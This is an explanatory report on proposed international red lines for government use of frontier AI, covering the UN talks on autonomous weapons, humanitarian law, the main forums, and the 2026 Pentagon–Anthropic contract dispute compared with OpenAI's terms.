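# International red lines on government use of frontier AI: proposals at the UN, in NATO and among Five Eyes partners

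## What a red line on government use of AI is, and who could adopt one

A red line on government use of artificial intelligence (AI) is a use that the parties to an agreement promise never to make. Typical proposals would ban weapons that select and attack people on their own, or bar AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for targeting, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically limits this use. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) since 2013. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes how the discussions have widened since 2023 to include software that helps people choose targets and plan operations.

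Writers on AI also use "red line" for limits that would not restrain a government. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on both uses and behaviours. Prohibitions on uses bind whoever deploys the system, while prohibitions on behaviours bind the developer, who must build a system that will not do the thing even when a user asks for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) also separates uses from behaviours. Under its candidate red lines for behaviour, AI systems must not physically attack humans, except possibly in authorised military applications that comply with the laws of war, and must not conduct "unauthorized" surveillance. A government could accept every item on that list and still field autonomous weapons and run any surveillance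 programme that its own law authorises. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of dialogues among leading AI scientists, is also about AI development, and its first item concerns systems that copy or improve themselves.

A red line must allow a yes-or-no judgement of whether a state has crossed it, while a principle is guidance on how to use AI well. For example, the Blueprint for Action, which 63 countries adopted at a summit on military AI in September 2024, calls for appropriate human involvement. Two armies could both follow that principle while fielding very different weapons.

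At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and ministers from 27 states and the European Union (EU) undertook to identify levels of risk that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a red line to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger outright instead of managing it. The Seoul thresholds are milder than those treaties because they are conditional, and a company may cross one if its safeguards work.

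An export control, such as the US rules on advanced AI chips, restricts what sellers may ship abroad. It constrains exporters and rivals but does not limit the exporting government's own use of AI. A supplier's contract can limit government use, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed such limits in 2026. But a contract binds one customer for as long as it lasts and creates no duty towards other states.

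National lawmakers have more practice with bans on use than the international debate might suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of them home to a frontier developer. Prohibitions on what someone does with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. But only 22 percent of all the provisions mapped are in binding law, and the best known of these laws, the EU's AI Act, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. An exemption like this excludes most of the uses discussed here.

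### Four uses that the proposals name

Of the proposed red lines, the one on using force without a human decision has the longest diplomatic history. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a loitering munition that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, then dives on it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, counts as autonomous weapons both landmines, which contain no AI, and certain loitering munitions already in service.

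That definition leaves out much of what frontier AI does in war. Decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action to a person who decides, and the ICRC paper explicitly excludes them. A general-purpose model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve would therefore fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, no matter how little time the officer spent on each name.

The examples for the other three uses have to be partly hypothetical. In the nuclear case, a computer classifies radar and satellite data as an incoming strike and sends the launch order before any official can check it. For mass surveillance, a city's cameras, installed to monitor traffic and crime, start identifying everyone who attends an opposition rally. For offensive cyber operations, an AI agent finds an unknown flaw in the software of a rival's power grid and exploits it without an operator choosing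 the target or the timing.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) gives a fair idea of how far opinion has settled on each. It summarises a closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025, and its red lines drew notable support but not full consensus. Participants wanted no AI system to select human targets without meaningful human control, be able to trigger a nuclear launch by itself, or monitor people for their political beliefs or lawful expression. On cyber operations, they proposed a ban on models that can communicate covertly and tight limits on model access to sensitive data, neither of which would stop a state from attacking another state's networks.

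The World Economic Forum piece offers three tests for a workable red line. The prohibited conduct should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. A ban on autonomous nuclear launch probably comes closest to passing all three. A ban on mass surveillance is the least clear, since states disagree about where lawful monitoring ends. A requirement for "human control" over weapons falls in between, because nearly everyone endorses the phrase but its meaning is disputed.

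### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the technology. Much of it appears in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and many of its rules also bind states outside the Protocol as customary law. (The United States signed the Protocol and never ratified it.)

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank nearly always meets that test. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned meets it only while they are using it, and a weapon programmed to recognise such trucks might strike an identical one carrying fleeing families. The rule is even harder to apply to people,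 because the law protects fighters from the moment they surrender or are incapacitated. According to the ICRC paper, a soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much alike to a sensor.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the attack happens. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know where or when it will strike, so in the ICRC's reading the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its operation. This is feasible for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea, but much less so for a swarm of drones over a town.

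The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. At present, calling off an attack by almost any autonomous weapon requires someone who is watching and can intervene.

Article 36 of the Protocol applies before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In its 2006 guide to these legal reviews, the ICRC interprets the duty as also covering off-the-shelf purchases and existing weapons after modifications that alter their function. On that interpretation, a software update that changed how a weapon recognises targets would require a new review. But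 each state reviews its own weapons, chooses its own procedure, and need consider only normal or expected use. When the guide was published, only a limited number of states were known to have a review procedure.

Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The International Court of Justice has affirmed that the clause still applies and called it an effective way to address fast-changing military technology. The clause is hard to use as a limit on AI because it contains no test that a weapons designer could apply and designates nobody to apply one.

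These rules apply in armed conflict. Human rights law and domestic law cover a state's peacetime surveillance of its own population and, for the most part, cyber operations that don't amount to armed conflict. Even in armed conflict, the rules on cyber operations may have gaps. *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, a report from the digital-policy project CADE, says that the ICRC considers existing law applicable to AI-assisted operations and has asked states to assess whether further limits are needed.

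### Does that law suffice?

At a UN arms conference in November 2026, Russian delegates argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). There is a serious case for relying on existing law, which already bans any weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, including autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. In the 2024 talks, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed categorical limits such as a ban on targeting people, arguing that whether an attack is lawful depends on context. A flat prohibition would sometimes forbid an attack that the law now permits, for example on enemy soldiers in an empty desert.

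Most governments at the 2026 conference took the opposite view, that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. ICRC (2026), in an advocacy paper, grants that the law already restricts autonomous weapons but adds that it "does not provide all the answers". It aims to prohibit the most unacceptable systems and restrict others. In an August 2026 appeal, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral red line" that humanity is close to crossing, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

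The better evidence for new rules is that states interpret the existing ones differently. In 2024 nearly all of them agreed that the law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control, but they split over whether it also forbids weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain afterwards. Austria, Mexico and Pakistan, among others, said it does. The United States disagreed and warned against confusing the legal duty with particular ways of meeting it. Those who say existing law suffices are right that it covers autonomous weapons, but two armies applying the same rule could still set different limits. A red line would fix the limit in advance but would also rule out some lawful attacks, and most of the disagreement among diplomats is over whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

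### From resolution to treaty

A General Assembly resolution is the easiest text to obtain and places the fewest demands on states. It can recommend action and start work at the UN. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly invited states to continue their discussions and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views, but it did not require any state to change what it does.

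A state that endorses a political declaration makes a public promise but takes on no legal obligation. The US Political Declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, had 58 endorsing states by the end of 2024. Breaking such a promise may damage a government's reputation, but a later government can drop it without any formal step.

Protocols and stand-alone treaties are legally binding, but only on the states that join them, unless a rule later becomes customary international law. A protocol attaches to an existing treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, has five protocols, on subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a state that joins the Convention must accept at least two of them. A stand-alone treaty does not depend on an existing one and can cover more. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel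 mines, for example, bans its parties from stockpiling, producing and transferring the mines as well as using them.

How firmly a text binds does not determine how much it forbids, so a political declaration could contain a true red line and a treaty could contain only principles.

### Who could adopt one

A forum's decision rule often determines what it can produce. The CCW decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision, and US and Russian opposition kept it from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026. The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, decides by majority, so the 2024 resolution on military AI passed even though Russia voted against it. A majority in the General Assembly could also open treaty negotiations, but it could not make the outvoted states join the treaty.

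Only the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in the Council's September 2025 debate on AI, the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council looks unable to make a binding decision on AI while that remains US policy.

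The table also covers the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held since 2023, and the G20 group of large economies.

| Forum | Who sits there | How it decides | Can its output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states parties | Consensus | Yes, through a protocol, for states that accept it |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | No, but it can start treaty talks |
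| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, for all UN members |
| NATO | 32 allies | Consensus | Its policies commit allies politically |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | No common voting rule; partners agree case by case | Joint statements do not |
| REAIM | States the hosts invite, with companies and experts | Each state chooses whether to endorse | No |
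| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | No |

NATO is a defence alliance and Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership, and neither was built to write general treaties. Their members could still agree on limits among themselves. Such a red line would restrain some of the heaviest government users of frontier AI, but it would not bind Russia or China, which belong to neither group.

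## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) blacklisted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, for refusing to lift two limits on military use. The limits concerned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both resemble red lines that some experts want states to adopt, but in this case a supplier set them as terms of sale. The court records of the dispute show in unusual detail how a government responds when a supplier insists on such terms.

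### From the contract to the blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a long and mostly undisputed account of the relationship. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon had not treated those prohibitions as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

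In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services, so no supplier could keep a limit stricter than the law.

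Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

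Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached an agreement for classified work the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

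### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. Much of the case depended on the fact that Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot afterwards read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

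The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. That court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Act covers any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges reasoned that even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the Act such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing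 En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding and had still won the 2025 contract. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations over the clause failed. That timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal triggered the exclusion, but it does less to explain why Hegseth also told contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

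On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it also reverses this one, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Despite the dispute, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in the California order.

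### The terms compared

OpenAI published excerpts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two clauses on 2 March. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms comes from the court record, so any comparison of the two companies' terms is incomplete.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use that the usage policy does not prohibit | "All lawful purposes" |
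| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | No further limit made public | No high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
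| Intelligence agencies | May use the models | Need a new agreement |
| Deployment | Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor | Cloud only, with safety systems that OpenAI runs |
| Supplier's view of use | None | OpenAI's own screening software and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's amended terms on surveillance are in one respect broader than Anthropic's. They are not limited to "mass" surveillance, and they explicitly mention personal data bought from commercial sources. But they prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which OpenAI's wording would not obviously cover.

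The weapons clauses differ more. Anthropic's limit applied regardless of the law. OpenAI's applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so its effect depends on those rules. The main rule is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. If a weapon passed these reviews and no other rule required human control over it, OpenAI's clause would not apply.

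OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This would rule out, for example, a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing its radio link, but a model in a data centre could in principle select targets for weapons that stay connected. OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is plausible for enforcement, but the agreement's written limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's.

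### When the law moves

A contract that permits "all lawful purposes" takes its limits from the law, so whoever can change the law can change what the contract allows. Congress can amend a surveillance statute. A president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which governs much of US foreign intelligence collection, without asking Congress, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some class of weapon, a clause that requires human control only where current policy does would no longer cover those weapons, even though the contract's wording had not changed.

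OpenAI says its contract guards against later changes to the relevant laws and policies by referring to them as they exist today. The published excerpts only partly support this. They give the date of Directive 3000.09, but elsewhere they refer to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which a lawyer could read as the versions in force when the AI is used. Unpublished clauses may resolve the ambiguity.

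The effect of a legal text can change when officials reinterpret it, even if the wording stays the same. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under an interpretation of the Patriot Act that the public learned of only in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2015. Until then, a supplier whose contract followed the government's view of the law would have had no grounds to object.

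Anthropic could not detect breaches of its policy because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the policy. OpenAI is better placed because it runs classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which it says let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. That would end the service but would not undo any breach that had already happened, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

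The appeals ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to resist the Pentagon's demands. The majority worried about a supplier shaping how a product operates in ways that deny its function. OpenAI's right to update classifiers on a running system arguably fits that description better than anything Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so a supplier's safety may depend less on its technical powers than on whether the Pentagon objects to how it uses them. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also argues that contractors face greater uncertainty, though CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

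### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If every supplier wrote its own rules for war, commanders would need to know each company's policy before they relied on its software. A company with different politics from Anthropic's could use its rules to obstruct operations that most voters support. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

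Two episodes made the worry more concrete. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call. The second concerned the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record say that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about Claude's role. This is weaker evidence because Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

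One of Anthropic's two arguments was that existing law leaves a gap on surveillance. A government agency can buy location histories and other personal records from data brokers, often without a warrant. Until recently no agency had enough analysts to combine such records into a file on every citizen, but AI removes that constraint. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) made a similar case to the appeals court, describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect. OpenAI may provide the best evidence for the gap. It says the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, yet OpenAI and the Pentagon still saw a need to add a clause on purchased data three days after they reached their deal.

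Anthropic's other argument to the Pentagon was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer is well placed to judge where its own product fails, and it can do so without taking a position on who should run a war. Anthropic also did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its systems to another supplier.

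Both sides have a point, but neither argument makes a supplier's contract a good way to set such limits in the long term. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and a limit that one company insists on lasts only until the customer finds a more willing supplier. The Pentagon's principle that elected institutions should decide also supports legislation, which would bind the military whichever model it bought. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers updated in April, discusses potential issues the dispute raises for Congress.

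### Allies and foreign nationals

The Pentagon's agreements with its suppliers also matter to other countries. The middle powers that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have no frontier developer, so their armed forces usually have to get the most capable models from abroad. Some get them through contractors' products. NATO, for example, acquired a version of Palantir's Maven, an AI-assisted intelligence and targeting system, in 2025. When a contractor builds a US company's model into such a product, allied users may depend on terms they did not negotiate. They may also have to adapt if Washington blacklists the supplier.

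Neither company's terms protect foreign nationals abroad from surveillance, even in countries such as Canada that are close intelligence partners of the United States. OpenAI's clauses cover US nationals and "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. For intelligence work, they refer to rules that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. Anthropic's prohibition covered Americans, and its policy expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limits on weapons apply regardless of the nationality of the people affected.

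### Amodei's proposal for an international taboo

Amodei had made a broader case for limits in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of very powerful AI. He wants democracies to use AI to defend themselves and to deny China advanced chips. But he also calls for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and says democracies should avoid uses of AI that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose.

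In the essay, Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate in every case, and would support new civil-liberties laws against them, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because they can help to defend a democracy, so he asks for close scrutiny and safeguards. His main fear is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey. The contract limits follow the same division. Only the limit on surveillance looks like a true red line, because Anthropic defended its weapons limit partly by saying that today's models are not reliable enough, which leaves room to lift it when they improve.

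Amodei wants democracies to bind themselves first, then use that precedent to build an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. He suggests that some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, should count as crimes against humanity. He does not propose a treaty text or a forum for negotiating one.

In the same essay he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except to prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism, because even dictatorships do not want a massive biological attack. This scepticism is consistent with the taboo he proposes if democracies can start it without their rivals' consent. But surveillance and propaganda help autocrats stay in power, so the shared interest he relies on for bioterrorism is missing. His plan also needs leading democracies to restrain themselves first, and the Pentagon adopted its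 "any lawful use" policy in the month the essay appeared.

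## Autonomous weapons: the UN talks in Geneva and New York

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the closest governments have come to a treaty on military AI. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed by consensus on a definition of these weapons and a list of prohibitions and duties. The list is not binding. It covers the conduct of armed forces, whereas many other texts on AI address companies. In November the CCW's 128 states parties gave the Group two more years to turn the list into an international instrument, but did not decide whether that instrument will be a treaty.

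### From 2013 to the 2026 draft

The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the Group, whose main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but no particular weapon or use is prohibited.

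Pressure for a treaty grew in 2023. In October Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, jointly asked states to conclude one by 2026. In December the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution a year later led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. These were open to states outside the CCW and covered ethics, human rights and security as well as the laws of war, but they had no mandate to draft rules.

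The drafting stayed in Geneva. In November 2023, CCW member states told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are components, such as definitions or prohibitions, that negotiators could later put into a treaty or a weaker instrument. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* called the mandate "weak and without ambition".

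Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, wrote a working draft and revised it over two and a half years. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In March 2026 In den Bosch conceded to Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that states would miss the 2026 deadline. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, warning that "the risks have intensified". They asked for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026).

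The text got shorter in the final week. On 3 September In den Bosch said he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as implying a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing among other issues, and both Austria and Brazil regretted its loss. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions. On the last evening the delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and adopted the report that night.

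### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under paragraph 25 of the report, an autonomous weapon consists of weapons and technological components that operate together. They must be "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with fatal results, and of doing all this while no human operator intervenes.

The most important word in the definition is "capable". Before the adoption, In den Bosch said for the record that the definition does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. The Group had considered proposals to include such criteria but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the definition by marketing a weapon for use against equipment if it could also kill people.

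The word "identify" also narrows the definition. An earlier draft covered systems that "can select and engage a target", and whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A system now has to identify, select and engage a target to be covered. If an analyst marked ten vehicles as hostile and a drone then chose which of them to strike, a government could argue that the drone was not an autonomous weapon because a human had identified the targets. The reference to death would also exclude a device that only catches small drones in a net, however independently it worked.

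Paragraph 25(b) deals with how precisely people have chosen the target. A system appears to fall outside the definition if the personnel planning an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation. It falls inside if they have given it only a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack. In den Bosch recorded this reading too, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability, because the same weapon, with the same capabilities, could attack one known formation one day and search for anything similar the next.

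In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, identifies a further problem. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that equipment counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. By that test, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In den Bosch said that it means the same, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and these roles can change from minute to minute. Read literally, paragraph 25 could cover every sensor and computer that could contribute, and states might then have to give each one the legal review that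 Article 36 requires for new weapons.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that the Group's working draft would not cover decision-support systems, and neither does the adopted wording. But if an army took a frontier model that recommends targets to an officer and connected it to drones that could act on its output without an operator, Sari's reading would make the model a component of an autonomous weapon, even though the software was the same.

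### What the draft would prohibit

Switzerland said the text follows a "two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of the others. The most important prohibition is in paragraph 32. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft, describes it as a ban on using an autonomous weapon when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. In a statement on the last evening, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among the provisions still phrased as "must".

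Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, so this prohibition mostly applies an existing rule to a new technology. That still has some value, because Russia and the United States joined the consensus and can no longer easily argue that the rule is irrelevant to autonomous weapons. But it is a weak red line, because the state using a weapon would be the first to judge whether anyone could have anticipated its effects.

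The draft omits several stricter limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC and Human Rights Watch both requested. Earlier drafts would also have allowed autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wants that limit restored because other objects, such as a bus that briefly carried soldiers, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

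The draft also no longer bans systems without human control. The November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as Digital Watch notes. By January 2026 the draft contained duties to keep control but did not make clear that a lack of control would make a weapon illegal. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. This ban would have closed a gap, because a state that breaches a duty of control can promise to do better with the same weapon, while a prohibition would oblige it to stop using it.

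### What it would restrict

Rules on development and testing would still apply to weapons that pass these tests. The July draft required states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions and to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability and explainability, meaning roughly that people can reconstruct what a system did and why. Other paragraphs covered legal reviews, bias and a responsible human chain of command.

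The requirement to understand the weapon is hard to meet for systems built on large neural networks, whose workings even their developers only partly understand. Some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In den Bosch kept the paragraph because many others valued it, but he added explanations of the terms and softened one duty. States would no longer have to ensure that someone actually understands a system's use and expected effects, only that these "can be understood". An army could probably meet that standard with good documentation, even if the commander had never read it.

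The draft has little on exports. Armenia wanted it to cover the transfer of these weapons and the risk that they end up with someone other than the intended buyer, and told the Group that the revised text left this out.

### What human control would require

Under the Group's draft, people control autonomous weapons largely by setting the limits within which a weapon may act, and they do much of this before launch. The draft does not require a person to approve every target. Such a rule would ban autonomous weapons altogether, since the definition covers only systems that can attack without an operator's intervention.

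The July draft listed four practical measures, and the ICRC urged states to keep all the detail. In den Bosch told the Group that part of this package followed the wording of its 2023 report, with clarifications to make it usable. The 2023 report advised states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. A commander can set such limits, for example by restricting a munition to 30 minutes over a stretch of open sea. But the 2023 text gave no maximum for time or area, so each army could set its own.

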